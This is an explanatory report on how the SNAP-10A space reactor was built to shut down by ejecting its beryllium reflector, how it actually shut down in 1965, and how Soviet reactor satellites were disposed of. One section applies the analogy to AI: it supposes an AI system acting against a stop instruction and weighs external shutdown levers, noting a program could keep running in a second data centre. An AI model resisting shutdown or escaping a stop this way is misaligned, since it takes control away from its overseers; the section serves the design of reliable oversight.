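# Passive Reactor Shutdown as a Model for Stopping AI Systems

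## Why does a reactor stop when its reflector is removed?

SNAP-10A was a small nuclear reactor that the United States launched into orbit on 3 April 1965 as part of Systems for Nuclear Auxiliary Power, a government programme to supply spacecraft with electricity. Its core, a bundle of fuel rods about 22 centimetres across and 31 long, could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself. It needed a reflector, a jacket of beryllium (a light metal) that sent escaping neutrons back into the fuel. When the reflector came off, the chain reaction died out without anything inside the core having to move or respond.

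That last property makes the design worth comparing with the newer problem of stopping an AI system that may not cooperate. The comparison depends on the physics, so this report explains that first.

### The chain reaction

A reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons. If one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, and a neutron from that fission does the same, the result is a chain reaction. Many neutrons don't cause fission, because some are absorbed by nuclei that don't split and others escape from the core, which engineers call leakage.

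A reactor's multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is 1, the neutron population holds steady and the reactor is critical, which is its normal operating state. The population grows when k is above 1 and shrinks when k is below 1. With no reflector, the SNAP-10A core had a k of about 0.86, so a thousand neutrons would become 860 in the next generation, then about 740, and fewer than one after fifty generations. The *SNAP 10A Reactor Design Summary*, issued in October 1964 by the reactor's builder, Atomics International, gives a neutron lifetime of about 6.5 millionths of a second, so fifty generations would take about a third of a millisecond.

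### Delayed neutrons and the dollar

A real reactor does not shut down that fast, because a few of its neutrons arrive late. More than 99% are prompt neutrons, which appear at the moment of fission. The fragments of the split nuclei release the rest, called delayed neutrons, after a fraction of a second to a minute or more. In SNAP-10A, the effective share of delayed neutrons was 0.008.

Nobody could run a reactor without this small share of delayed neutrons. If every neutron were prompt and k rose to 1.001, the power would multiply several million times in a tenth of a second, too fast for any motor to turn a control. When k is only slightly above 1 in a real reactor, the prompt neutrons alone are not enough to sustain the reaction. The power can therefore rise only as the delayed neutrons appear, which takes seconds or minutes.

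Reactivity measures how far a reactor is above or below the point at which its chain reaction just sustains itself. It equals (k − 1)/k, which is zero when the reactor is critical. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, where one dollar equals the delayed-neutron fraction. For SNAP-10A, a dollar was a reactivity of 0.008, and a cent was a hundredth of that. Between zero and one dollar, the delayed neutrons limit how fast the power rises. Above one dollar, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction alone, and the power can rise uncontrollably within milliseconds.

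### What the beryllium does

The share of its neutrons that a core leaks depends largely on its size, because neutrons arise throughout the volume and escape through the surface. Doubling a core in every dimension multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. Most neutrons in a large power-station reactor start far from the edge, whereas none in SNAP-10A started more than about 11 centimetres from the side. Atomics International put SNAP-10A's loss at about 40 percent of all neutrons without an adequate reflector around the core.

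Beryllium helps because its nuclei are light and absorb very few neutrons. A neutron that enters the metal bounces from nucleus to nucleus in random directions, and some of these paths lead back into the fuel. The SNAP-10A reflector, a sleeve about five centimetres thick, had to return only some of the neutrons that leaked out. k equals the value it would have in an infinitely large core, where nothing leaks, multiplied by the fraction of neutrons that stay in. If the bare core keeps 60 percent of its neutrons and has a k of 0.86, the value for an infinite core is about 1.4, and the reaction sustains itself once about 70 percent stay in. Very roughly, then, the beryllium had to cut leakage from 40 percent of neutrons to 30 percent.

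The core was designed to need a reflector partly to save weight. The reflector and its controls made up 107 pounds (49 kilograms) of the 499-pound nuclear system. A core big enough to run without one would have needed more fuel and a wider radiation shield, and the shield was already the heaviest part.

The reflector also gave the designers a simple means of control. Most power reactors use control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the SNAP designers varied the leakage instead. *Zirconium Hydride Reactor Control Reflector Systems Summary Report*, a 1972 history of these reflectors by Horton and Kurzeka, describes control as closing "windows" in the beryllium. SNAP-10A had four windows, each with a rotating half-cylinder of beryllium called a control drum. Turning a drum outward left a gap in the sleeve through which neutrons escaped, and turning it back inward closed the gap. Atomics International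 gave these reactivities for the reactor at room temperature, and the values of k follow from the formula above.

| Arrangement | Reactivity (dollars) | k |
|---|---|---|
| Reflector on, all four drums in | +3.00 | 1.025 |
| Reflector on, two drums in | −1.30 | 0.990 |
| Reflector on, all drums out | −5.60 | 0.957 |
| No reflector | −21.00 | 0.856 |

The reactor was launched with all its drums turned out. On the start command, springs were to snap two of them in, leaving the reactor 1.30 dollars short of critical. Motors would then turn the other two inward by half a degree every 150 seconds, and the designers expected the reactor to become critical after about seven hours. They chose the slow pace mainly to give the core's temperature time to respond to each step. With every drum in, a cold reactor would have three dollars of excess reactivity, far more than enough for its power to run away.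 But a core loses reactivity as it heats up, and in SNAP-10A the effects of heat and power removed 2.25 of those three dollars. Slower changes in the fuel over a year of running would remove another 0.33, leaving a margin of 0.42.

Losing the whole reflector removes far more reactivity than these amounts. Atomics International put the loss at about 21 dollars, with about 17 of those lost in the first seven degrees of outward swing by the reflector's two halves. The drums could not compensate because they were part of the reflector and left with it. By the standard approximation, a sudden loss of 21 dollars immediately cuts the fission rate to about one twenty-second of its previous value. The remaining fission fades over the following minutes as the delayed neutrons run out. The fission fragments stay radioactive and keep heating the fuel long after the chain reaction stops. Engineers therefore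 ask separately whether a stopped system has reached a safe state, in which it does no further harm.

A bare core gains reactivity from any nearby material that scatters neutrons back into it, including the human body. Atomics International tested this with blocks of paraffin in place of people, and later with a pair of coveralls stuffed with 200 pounds of plastic pellets and paraffin. One person leaning against the bare core added about 1.10 dollars of reactivity, which is little compared with the 21 dollars by which the core falls short of critical. The company estimated that deep water on all sides would bring the bare core to 1.30 dollars above critical, give or take 0.80, and that burial in sand with 26 percent moisture would be just enough to make it critical. Workers therefore clamped a sleeve of watertight empty cells and boron powder, a strong neutron absorber, around the core for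 transport. In orbit, where there is no water or sand, removing the reflector was enough to stop the reactor.

### Words for stopping

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, which an operator or an automatic system can start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Scram*, gives the rapid insertion of control rods as the usual method. Ejecting a reflector also shuts the reactor down, but it does so by removing something the reaction needs rather than adding something that suppresses it.

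Fail-safe equipment is designed so that a particular failure, such as loss of power, leaves the system in a safe state. A device that is fail-safe against a power cut may still not reach a safe state if a hinge jams.

In a de-energise-to-trip design, current holds the stop back and a loss of current releases it. SNAP-10A had a stop of this kind for ground tests. Horton and Kurzeka describe an electromagnetic clutch that held each drum in place against wound-up springs. When the current stopped, the springs threw the drum outward in less than three tenths of a second. An energise-to-trip stop needs power to act. The main way to release the reflector in orbit was of this second kind. It sent a current through a heater, which weakened the band around the reflector's two halves until it broke.

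Passive shutdown relies on stored energy or natural forces, such as a compressed spring or gravity, rather than on outside power or an operator. SNAP-10A's shutdown was only partly passive, because springs pushed the reflector away but the main release needed a current first. Inherent shutdown goes further and follows from the physics or materials of the system, with no device that has to act. SNAP-10A had only inherent control, which regulates a reactor's power but does not shut it down. Voss (1984) explains in *SNAP Reactor Overview* that the reactor's reactivity fell strongly as temperature rose, which kept it stable over its operating life. At working temperature, the loss was 0.29 cents per degree Fahrenheit. If the core ran hot, it lost reactivity and the power fell; if it ran cool, the power rose again. The plan was to leave the drums alone after the first 72 hours and let this effect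 keep the reactor steady.

A spurious trip is a shutdown that was neither needed nor ordered. SNAP-10A's flight ended with one. According to Voss, a voltage regulator sent false commands after 43 days, and the reactor shut down early. The opposite error is a scram system that does not work when it is needed. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* calls this an "anticipated transient without scram" and lists it among the worst-case accidents. A designer who makes shutdown easier to trigger in order to avoid this failure will usually get more spurious trips.

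### The AI question

People ordinarily stop an AI system by sending an instruction to it or to the software around it. The instruction may fail because the system has a fault, carries on with its task regardless, or acts against the instruction. If the system's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, its makers may not have foreseen that it would act against the instruction. A stop that needs the system's cooperation is least reliable in the cases where people would most want one. Some people therefore want a stop that works whatever the system does, as in SNAP-10A, where nothing in the core could hold the reflector on.

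The "reflector" of a computing system would be something outside the program that the program needs in order to run. Electrical power is the plainest candidate, and the chips are another. Permission could also serve, if the hardware ran only with an authorisation that lapses unless someone renews it. Each of these brings the same difficulties that reactor engineers face. Any part of the shutdown path, which is everything that must work between the decision to stop and the stop itself, can fail. The thing taken away must also be hard to replace. Wet sand could replace beryllium as the reflector around a bare core, and a program that runs in two data centres could keep running in the second if the first were shut off. The effect of the stop on everything else matters too. A reactor shut down in a high orbit harms nobody for a long time, but shutting down a computer that is helping to run a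 hospital might harm people.

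## How was SNAP-10A built to eject its reflector?

SNAP-10A was meant to run for a year and then shut down permanently. The reactor would stay in an orbit 700 nautical miles (1,300 kilometres) up for about 3,800 years, long enough for its radioactive fission products to decay before it fell back to Earth. This depended on the chain reaction stopping at the end of the mission. Nobody could go up and stop it by hand, so the mechanism for ejecting the reflector had to work after a year of heat, radiation and vacuum.

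Atomics International described that machinery in its 1964 design summary. In 1966, after the flight, it issued a final report on three years of component testing. A few details had changed by then.

### Hinges, band and springs

The beryllium sleeve was split lengthwise into two halves. Each half rested on two hinges at the bottom, and a steel band around the top held both halves shut against stops on the reactor vessel. Small springs in the band kept it under about 165 pounds (75 kilograms) of tension as the metal beneath it expanded and contracted with temperature.

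Two stronger springs sat compressed under each half. They were made of René 41, a nickel alloy that keeps its strength when hot. Each pushed upward with about 100 pounds of force when cold and about 85 at working temperature. The springs pushed near the seam between the halves, inside the line of the hinges, so their force tended to tip each half outward, and only the band held the halves in place.

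When the band parted, the reflector halves swung away from the core. At about 15 degrees, a pin in each hinge slid clear of the curved surface it had been holding down, and the hinge separated. By then the half was moving fast enough to separate from its springs. The engineers checked this motion by experiment. Electrical wiring still connected the halves to the reactor and kept them from drifting away completely.

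During launch and until start-up, a heat shield covered the reactor and limited how far the reflector halves could swing, but it left them room to move at least seven degrees. That was enough to shut the reactor down, since the first seven degrees removed about 17 of the 21 dollars of reactivity.

The designers worried most about self-welding, in which clean metal surfaces pressed together in a vacuum bond to each other. The reflector had to sit very close to the vessel because a wider gap would have reduced reactivity. As the reactor first reached full power, the clearance at the tightest point narrowed to five thousandths of an inch (0.13 millimetres). The designers put ceramic coatings on the hinges and on the bolts that touched the stops, and flexible graphite between the band and its supports.

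Atomics International also compared the force of the springs with the strongest bond it thought possible. At working temperature, the springs turned each half with a moment of about 440 inch-pounds (50 newton-metres), roughly twice what such a bond could resist. Hot springs slowly lose force, but even on a pessimistic estimate of that loss, the company expected them to overcome the strongest bond for at least 100 years. It expected the real bonds to be about a tenth as strong, in which case the springs would still work after several thousand years, though no test could check that figure.

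### The heated link

According to SNAP-10A's engineers, one short section of the band holding the reflector was a metal link with an electric heater inside. The heater weakened the link until the band's tension pulled it apart. This was slower than the explosive bolt that popular accounts often say released the reflector.

The link was a hollow cylinder of René 41, about five millimetres across with a wall a fifth of a millimetre thick, and it contained a coil of tungsten wire on a ceramic bobbin. During normal operation, the link was at about 500°F (260°C). Current through the coil heated the link to about 1,700°F (930°C), and the springs in the band pulled it apart. In 1964, Atomics International reported that separation took about 15 seconds at 22 volts and used less than 1,400 joules. In 1966, it gave figures of 30 seconds and 1,800 joules.

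SNAP-10A carried 14 squibs, small explosive charges fired by an electric current, which may be where the confusion began. They worked in pairs, and either squib in a pair could pull that pair's pin. Four of the seven pins locked the control drums in their outward position for launch. Two more held bellows that gave the liquid coolant room to expand, and the last held the band of the heat shield. The explosives therefore helped start the reactor by freeing the drums to turn inward, but had no part in ejecting the reflector.

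### Four ways to part the band

Operators could order the ejection themselves. Before lift-off, they could send the command through the umbilical, the cable between the launch pad and the vehicle. Afterwards, they could send it by radio whenever the satellite was within range of a ground station. In the 1964 design, a radio command had to pass through a one-minute timer and a one-hour timer before current reached the heater. In 1966, Atomics International instead described a direct connection from the command to the relay that powered the heater, so that operators could still eject the reflector if the automatic circuit failed. The direct version probably flew, since the company described it after the flight.

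The automatic circuit activated when the power supply, nominally 28 volts, fell to 22.75 volts. Two sensors both had to close their contacts to start the one-minute timer. If the voltage recovered within the minute, the sensors and the timer reset. If it stayed low, the circuit signalled the Agena, the rocket stage that had carried the reactor up and remained attached to it, to switch to its end-of-life batteries. The one-hour timer then started, to leave time for recording data about the failure. At the end of the hour, a relay closed and sent current to the heater.

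A loss of electrical power started this sequence, but the sequence needed electrical power to finish, which made it an energise-to-trip stop. The designers had built the heater for 22 to 28 volts, and in tests the timer's speed control stopped working below 22. The trip point was less than a volt above the level at which the equipment might not work, so the batteries had to keep the voltage from falling much further while the sequence ran. A dead battery or a broken wire to the heater would have left the reflector in place.

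Both sensors had to close, which made a false ejection less likely but meant that one stuck sensor could block a necessary one. The delays also guarded against false alarms. Ground controllers had to arm the circuit by command after the reactor had settled, and after that nothing could disarm it in flight.

Three other alarms could not eject the reflector. They responded to a loss of coolant, to coolant leaving the reactor below 780°F (415°C) and to coolant leaving it above 1,285°F (695°C). Each caused the Agena to record data and later transmit it to the ground. An overheating SNAP-10A would have kept its reflector until somebody sent the command or the voltage dropped. This omission was less serious because the core lost reactivity as it heated up, but the automatic shutdown still relied heavily on one symptom, a drop in voltage.

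The temperature-actuated release device needed no wires and no command. It was a stainless steel rod inside a molybdenum tube, about a foot long, beside the pipe that carried hot coolant out of the reactor. The coolant was NaK, a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium. A notched stud joined the rod to the tube at one end and also pinned together two overlapping ends of the band.

Steel expands much more than molybdenum when heated. As the reactor warmed up, the free end of the rod moved relative to the tube, and at about 925°F (495°C) a ring snapped shut behind a step on the rod, which kept the rod from shrinking back. If the coolant pipe later cooled, the trapped rod pulled harder on the stud until, at about 500°F (260°C), the stud broke at its notch and released the band.

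The designers intended the device to respond to two failures, a coolant stoppage and a leak, either of which would let the outlet pipe go cold. It would not shut down a reactor that was too hot, or one that was working properly but that its operators wanted to stop. Operators also could not cool the reactor fully and restart it, because cooling it that far would have broken the stud.

This device probably flew, though that is not quite certain. Atomics International included the temperature device in its 1966 description of the shutdown system. The company also wrote that the parts it flew hardly differed from the parts it tested. On a worksheet about the device's tests, FS-4, the unit that went into orbit, appears to be circled among the units that carried the device, though the circle is hand-drawn and the scan is poor. But Horton and Kurzeka's 1972 history mentions only the heated link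 and the melting of the band on re-entry. The 1965 shutdown does not settle the matter, because telemetry showed that the heated link had received current.

Re-entry was the last way to release the reflector. If the band were still whole when the satellite fell back, heating by the air would melt a brazed joint in the link at about 300,000 feet (91 kilometres) or, if that failed, the whole band at about 285,000 feet (87 kilometres). The ejection springs might have lost their force after 3,800 years, but Atomics International calculated that the air would separate the reflector without them. The falling vehicle would swing from side to side, and each half of the reflector would come away while it was on the side sheltered from the airflow.

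This path could not stop a reactor in orbit. It was meant to help the reactor break up. A reflector still in place would shade the reactor's supports from the heat and delay the reactor's separation from the rest of the vehicle. The designers wanted the fuel rods to scatter at about 240,000 feet (73 kilometres) and burn up in the air. They expected the reactor to reach the ground more or less intact if the beryllium reflector had welded firmly to the vessel.

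| Release path | What set it off | Signal | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground command | An order from operators | By cable or radio | Needed for the relay and heater |
| Low-voltage trip | Supply down to 22.75 volts for a minute, then an hour's delay | From sensors on board | Needed for the timers, relays and heater |
| Temperature device | Coolant pipe cooling to about 500°F after passing 925°F | None | None |
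| Re-entry | Heating by the air from about 300,000 feet down | None | None |

Horton and Kurzeka mention another way to shut down SNAP reactors in orbit: driving the control drums outward with their motors. On SNAP-10A, springs held two of the four drums in, so the motors could have taken a cold core only to 1.30 dollars below critical, a small margin.

### What a loss of 21 dollars does

A loss of 21 dollars takes a running reactor to a reactivity of −0.168, or a k of about 0.86. Power suddenly falls to about one twenty-second of its previous level, a fraction set by the delayed neutrons. In a reactor running steadily, the prompt neutrons alone fall one dollar short of sustaining the reaction, and the delayed neutrons make up the difference. Without the reflector, the shortfall is 22 dollars. The delayed neutrons come from the fragments of earlier fissions, so for a moment they keep arriving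 at nearly the old rate. But with a shortfall 22 times as large, they can sustain a neutron population only about one twenty-second the size.

SNAP-10A produced 39.5 kilowatts of heat, and ejecting the reflector would have cut its fission power to about 1.8 kilowatts. The neutrons adjust in well under a millisecond, much faster than a block of beryllium can swing, so the power would have fallen as the halves moved. After the first seven degrees, it would have been down to one eighteenth, or 2.2 kilowatts. The slowest delayed neutrons come from fragments with a half-life of about 55 seconds, so once the faster ones have gone, the fission rate halves about once a minute.

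The 21 dollars is a round figure. In a cold reactor with every drum in, ejecting the complete reflector takes reactivity from 3 dollars above critical to 21 below, so the reflector is worth 24 dollars. With 24, the calculated drop would be to one twenty-fifth, a difference that doesn't affect the design.

### Running with the controller off

Cutting the power to SNAP-10A's controls did not shut down the reactor. In the flight version, each of the two motor-driven drums had a spring-held brake that only current could release, so the drums stayed where they were when the power was lost. In the ground-test version, a loss of current let springs throw the drums outward.

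The designers meant the core's temperature effect to keep the reactor steady without its controller. A ground unit called FS-3, built to the flight design, ran for 10,000 hours from January 1965 to March 1966. Its operators switched the controller off after 72 hours, once the reactor had settled, and the drums did not move again until hour 9,355, when the operators stepped them inward to raise the temperature. In orbit, the ground team left the controller on for about 150 hours, and the reactor regulated itself for the rest of the 43-day run.

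The ground unit's electrical output fell from 515 watts at the start to 415 after 90 days. This was within the range Atomics International had predicted but below the 500 watts the system was meant to supply.

The temperature effect would also have kept the reactor running if every release device had failed. Atomics International analyzed this failure in 1964. As the fuel burned up and leaked hydrogen, the reactor would lose reactivity. The core would then cool slightly, which would restore the reactivity and slow both the burnup and the hydrogen loss. The company calculated four cases with different rates of wear in the coolant pump and the radiator coating. When the coolant had almost stopped circulating, 32 to 70 years after start-up, the reactor would still be producing 2.6 to 6 kilowatts of heat.

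The reactor would keep running at low power even without cooling. When the coolant stopped flowing, the power would settle at between 82 and 370 watts. If the coolant leaked away entirely, it would settle at between 5.5 and 170 watts. None of these events would destroy the core, and the company concluded that the reactor could run at low power almost indefinitely. Its calculation ran to the end of the 3,800-year orbit. A reactor still running then would come down with newly made fission products in it, which the long orbit was meant to prevent.

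### How reliable was the release?

In 1966, Atomics International estimated the reliability of the heated link at 0.998 for a one-year mission and gave the temperature device the same figure. It estimated 0.995 for the pair of low-voltage sensors and 0.994 for the timers. The sensors and timers could fail either by acting when nothing was wrong or by not acting when something was. The company's overall table appears to give the heated link and the temperature device a joint reliability of 0.996, the rounded product of their individual figures. Multiplying the figures treats both parts as having to work properly, which makes sense for the mission as a whole because a premature release by either device would have ended it.

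These figures rest on few tests. Four heated links spent 90 days hot and in a vacuum, and all four parted when the engineers switched on the heaters. A fifth parted after seven days of the same treatment, even though the electrical resistance of its heater had fallen by more than the permitted 10 percent. Two temperature devices each survived vibration, ten cycles of heating and cooling, and about 1,000 hours of endurance testing, and the engineers loaded 25 more until they broke. The timers had more problems. One failed during radiation testing because of how its drive was lubricated, so the engineers changed the lubrication method. Another malfunctioned at low voltage after 90 days, then completed 2,000 cycles at the normal 28 volts.

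Horton and Kurzeka report that when the ground unit's 10,000-hour run ended, the operators sent current to its heated link and the band came free. They had left out the ejection springs, so the test showed that the link still worked after more than a year, but not that the halves would have swung clear.

A few successful tests cannot establish a reliability as high as 0.998. A link that worked only half the time would still pass four tests out of four about once in every 16 attempts. Showing a reliability of 0.998 with 95 percent confidence from tests alone would take about 1,500 tests without a failure. Atomics International acknowledged that so few items could not provide adequate statistics, and it also drew on development tests, experience with similar parts and calculated margins of strength. Its figures are best taken as engineering judgement.

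The two devices' failure probabilities also can't simply be multiplied. If the heated link and the temperature device were independent, and either could always eject the reflector alone, both would fail in the same year about four times in a million. But if the heated link failed when operators ordered a hot, healthy reactor to stop, the temperature device could not help. Both devices also released the same band and depended on the same hinges and springs. The company rated the rest of the reflector assembly, including the band but not the drum drives, at 0.998 for a year, or two failures in a thousand. Not every fault in those parts would have prevented an ejection, but even a small share of two in a thousand is far more than four in a million.

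Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. On SNAP-10A, the obvious candidate was self-welding between the beryllium and the vessel. In 1964, Atomics International calculated the combined reliability of two routes to ejection, the shutdown devices and the melting of the band on re-entry. It used the usual formula for two independent chances, R₁ + R₂ − R₁R₂, where each R is the probability that one route works, and concluded that the whole system was extremely reliable. The formula holds only if nothing can defeat both routes, and the company acknowledged that a strong enough weld might have done so. It thought such a weld extremely unlikely, and had reasons to in the coatings and the strength of the springs. However, it had not been able to test the release devices after a year in space, and it said they might fail.

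## What happened when space reactors had to shut down in orbit?

SNAP-10A ran for 43 days in 1965 and then lost its reflector without a command from the ground. The likely cause was an electrical fault in the Agena, the rocket stage that served as its spacecraft. The operators had never switched on the reactor's automatic shutdown circuit, so it played no part. The Soviet Union later flew reactors on 31 radar satellites, which had to send their reactors to a higher orbit at the end of a mission. Two of those reactors fell back to Earth instead.

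### The flight of SNAP-10A

An Atlas rocket lifted the reactor and the Agena from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 3 April 1965. The reactor was designed to last a year, but Atomics International describes this first flight as a scheduled 90-day test. Voss, who reviewed the SNAP programme for the US Air Force in 1984, reports that the operators sent the start command 3.7 hours after launch. The reactor went critical within six hours of the command.

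The Agena also carried an ion engine, an experimental thruster that produces a tiny push by expelling electrically charged caesium atoms. During the reactor's first week, contamination and arcing at the engine's terminals made its high-voltage supply cut out and restart. The resulting interference disrupted the system that kept the spacecraft pointing the right way. The Agena swung severely, and much of the data it sent down was unreadable.

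The operators switched the engine off until they could understand the problem. They also left the reactor's malfunction and shutdown circuits unarmed, because interference from the engine might have made them misbehave. Once armed, the circuits couldn't be disarmed in flight, so arming them while the engine was off would have left them open to interference if the engine ran again.

With the engine off, its batteries no longer needed charging, which cut the demand for power by up to 100 watts. The reactor was supplying a little over 500 watts. The operators kept the Agena's scientific experiments running almost continuously to use some of the surplus.

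The reactor itself behaved much as ground tests had predicted. After 600 to 700 hours at full power, the electrical insulation in its converter was deteriorating faster than expected, which reduced its output by about ten watts. The data showed no sign of a bigger problem.

On 16 May, the ground stations lost contact. When they regained it 40 hours later, the spacecraft was in a state that Voss, quoting a 1966 performance report, calls "inconsistent with any logical mode of operation". Several independent electrical parts had failed. Other changes made sense only as responses to ground commands, but nobody had sent any. Both halves of the reflector had swung away from the core and were hanging by their cables. The reactor was producing no power, and the Agena was running on its backup batteries.

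The Agena's command system and alternating-current supply had failed. Without alternating current, the spacecraft lost about half of its data channels and the gyroscopes that controlled its attitude. The failure batteries ran out on 21 May, and the spacecraft stopped transmitting.

### What the investigators concluded

Atomics International and Lockheed, the Agena's contractor, investigated using the data they had received and ground tests of the electrical system. They concluded that the most plausible cause was false commands from the Agena's command decoder, which turned radio signals from the ground into electrical pulses for the equipment on board. Trouble in the voltage regulator had probably caused high voltage, which had probably damaged the decoder. Short accounts of the flight, such as an early summary by Voss, often leave out the decoder and attribute the commands to the regulator.

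Atomics International's 1965 report on tests of the two vehicles' wiring, *SNAP 10A FSEM-3 Agena Compatibility Test*, shows how the voltage could have risen. The reactor's converter behaved roughly like a 66-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1.7 ohms. Nobody could turn the reactor up and down to match each change in demand, so the regulator drew whatever current the equipment didn't need. It adjusted its own resistance to keep the combined resistance of the regulator and the equipment at about 1.4 ohms. By the voltage-divider formula, that held the supply at 66 × 1.4/(1.4 + 1.7), or about 30 volts. If the regulator stopped drawing current, the voltage would rise towards 66, and it would rise more if the equipment was using less current.

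The investigators considered two explanations for the regulator's failure. One of its parts may have broken on its own, or the regulator may have been overloaded because the spacecraft was using less power or the reactor's controller had raised the output. They could not determine which malfunction came first.

If the second explanation is right, the idle ion engine may have played a part. The investigators ruled out interference from the engine, along with heat, radiation, collision and explosion. But leaving the engine idle also reduced the load, which meant more work for the regulator. The experiments left running made up some of the difference, but it is unknown whether the rest mattered.

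Ejecting the reflector by radio took two interlocking commands, to guard against a single stray signal. Both commands passed through the same decoder, however, so the interlock offered little protection against common-cause failure, because a damaged decoder could produce both.

The designers had thought about electrical failure mainly as a loss of power. In the compatibility tests, engineers ran the main supply at either 28 or 23.5 volts. They chose the lower voltage to show that everything still worked when the mission was close to failing. The reactor's automatic shutdown circuit had no detector for high voltage.

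### The automatic shutdown that nobody armed

Arming switched on two functions. The Agena would record diagnostic data for the engineers if the coolant leaked, its temperature went out of range or the voltage dropped, and a lasting drop in voltage would trigger automatic ejection of the reflector. The operators couldn't turn on the recording without also turning on the automatic ejection, and they couldn't undo the arming afterwards.

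Their choice to do without both is understandable. A false ejection would have ended the mission, with no way to restart the reactor, and they had just seen the ion engine disrupt the spacecraft's other systems. But for 43 days, a deliberate shutdown depended almost entirely on a radio command. The only other protection in orbit was the temperature device, if it was aboard, which responded only to a cold coolant pipe.

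An armed circuit probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since it was designed to detect low voltage and the fault was apparently high voltage. But if the damaged decoder had produced a different set of false commands and left the reflector in place, the operators could not have ordered the ejection, because they were out of contact for 40 hours and the command system no longer worked when contact returned. The temperature device would not have triggered while the reactor was hot and working normally, so the reactor might have run for decades.

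The safe ending was therefore due partly to luck and partly to the design. A false command could eject the reflector, but no command could put it back, which is very useful when a spacecraft's electronics are issuing commands at random. The drawback was that a spurious shutdown lost the mission 47 of its 90 planned days. Nobody depended on SNAP-10A's electricity, but the same mistake would have been much more serious on a satellite that people relied on.

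The shutdown tested the release machinery in real conditions. After six weeks of heat and vacuum, the heated link parted and the springs pushed the halves clear. Horton and Kurzeka report that the data showed no sign of self-welding, which had worried the designers most. This is encouraging, but it comes from one ejection, and the machinery was supposed to work after a year. Horton and Kurzeka also write that the halves ejected "on command", by which they mean a signal from the Agena. According to the investigators, no person had sent that signal.

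The recommendations that Voss reproduces from the performance report follow closely from what went wrong:

- Diagnosis and automatic shutdown should be separate functions.
- Operators should be able to switch the automatic shutdown both on and off.
- The circuits should detect high voltage as well as low.
- The whole spacecraft should have backup protection against a failed regulator, and its vital control equipment should be better able to withstand high voltage.
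- There should be more spare tape recorders, failure batteries and key instruments.
- Engineers should find out what overloads the regulator before a second flight.

The second of these is debatable. An automatic stop that people can switch off may be off when they need it, so a designer who worries about careless or hurried operators might prefer one that stays on. On SNAP-10A, though, the operators never armed the circuit, because arming was irreversible and brought an unwanted risk along with the diagnosis they wanted. The recommended version would at least have let them use it whenever the ion engine was off.

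There was no second flight to test these changes. The SNAP-10A programme ended in June 1966, and the United States stopped its work on space reactors in 1973.

### When stopping the reaction is not enough

SNAP-10A started up in the orbit where it was meant to stay, so once its chain reaction stopped, it needed to do nothing more for thousands of years. The Soviet radar satellites flew much lower because they tracked ships, and radar echoes weaken steeply with distance. At that height, the thin upper air soon drags a satellite down. A reactor that had shut down would still have brought its radioactive fission products down with it, so it also had to climb to a higher orbit to be safe.

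Soviet radar ocean reconnaissance satellites (RORSATs) were built to move their reactors to a higher orbit at the end of each mission. *Status of Soviet RORSAT*, a CIA memo dated 5 December 1977, describes how a section that probably held the reactor separated and rose from about 140 nautical miles (260 kilometres) to about 500 (930 kilometres), where it would stay for more than 500 years. The memo concerns Kosmos 954, which was still in its low orbit at the time. The CIA believed that the satellites had a fail-safe mechanism that would start the climb when certain conditions were met.

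Seven weeks later, on 24 January 1978, Kosmos 954 fell back into the atmosphere and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. In March, the CIA's *Cosmos 954* (1978) described it as the only one of these satellites that had failed to send its reactor to a disposal orbit, although the programme had suffered many other failures in the previous few years.

If the CIA was right about the mechanism, the case shows that calling a system "fail-safe" means little unless someone specifies the failure. A sensor can start the climb to a higher orbit without help from the ground, but the climb also needs a working rocket motor and a spacecraft pointing the right way, so a loss of power or attitude control can prevent it. In the terms used for reactor trips, the climb was a demanding energise-to-trip action. SNAP-10A's designers avoided the need for it by launching their reactor into a high orbit,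 which they could do because it did not have to carry a radar close to the sea.

After Kosmos 954, Soviet engineers added a backup. If the climb failed, the satellite would eject the fuel core from the rest of the reactor, so that the core would meet the air unprotected and burn up more completely. Both the Soviet reactor and SNAP-10A had beryllium reflectors. SNAP-10A separated the reflector from the fuel by ejecting the reflector. Ejecting the Soviet core had the same effect, but its main purpose was to disperse the fuel high in the atmosphere. American designers had planned a similar end for SNAP-10A's fuel rods after their long wait in orbit.

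The new system was soon needed. On 28 December 1982, Kosmos 1402 failed to raise its reactor to a higher orbit. The core was ejected as intended, fell separately early in 1983 and burned up over the Atlantic. This was a better result than the debris in Canada, and the backup did not depend on the failed rocket. It was still the worse of the two safe states, because it spread the fission products thinly through the upper atmosphere, while the first plan would have kept them away from people until most had decayed.

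Kosmos 1900 came closest to repeating the SNAP-10A emergency. Its controllers lost contact in the spring of 1988 and could no longer send the reactor to a higher orbit. The satellite sank for months. On 30 September, with re-entry near, its automatic system separated the reactor and raised it to an orbit that was lower than planned but high enough to last a long time.

In both cases, the operators could no longer send commands, but the reactor still ended in an acceptable state. Kosmos 1900 reached that state because an automatic system was on and working, whereas SNAP-10A reached it because a broken decoder happened to send the right commands. It would be a mistake to rate the two designs about equally on the basis of these outcomes alone.

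The Soviet record also gives a rough failure rate for such systems in service. Two of 31 satellites failed to reach a disposal orbit, or about one in fifteen, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in a hundred to one in five. Even the low end of that range is several times worse than the two-in-a-thousand failure rate that Atomics International estimated for its heated link. The comparison isn't quite fair, since lifting a reactor by several hundred kilometres is far harder than parting a steel band. But it does suggest how much reliability a design can lose when the reactor has to travel to reach its safe state.

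### Rules and new designs

The Soviet accidents helped produce the main international rules on space reactors, a set of nonbinding principles that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1992. Under these principles, a reactor may run in low Earth orbit only if it moves to a sufficiently high orbit afterwards, and it should have a highly reliable disposal system. No reactor should go critical before it reaches its operating orbit or its path to another planet. The parts that matter for safety should be redundant, physically separate and independent. SNAP-10A's paired commands shared a decoder, so they would have had trouble meeting the standard of independence.

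These rules specify the state a reactor must end up in and let designers decide how to stop the chain reaction. American designers have only one shutdown in space to guide them, a spurious trip of SNAP-10A. That reactor was still the only one the United States had put into orbit when Aviation Week's *Space Nuclear Ambitions Face A Defining Test* appeared in 2026, 61 years after the launch.

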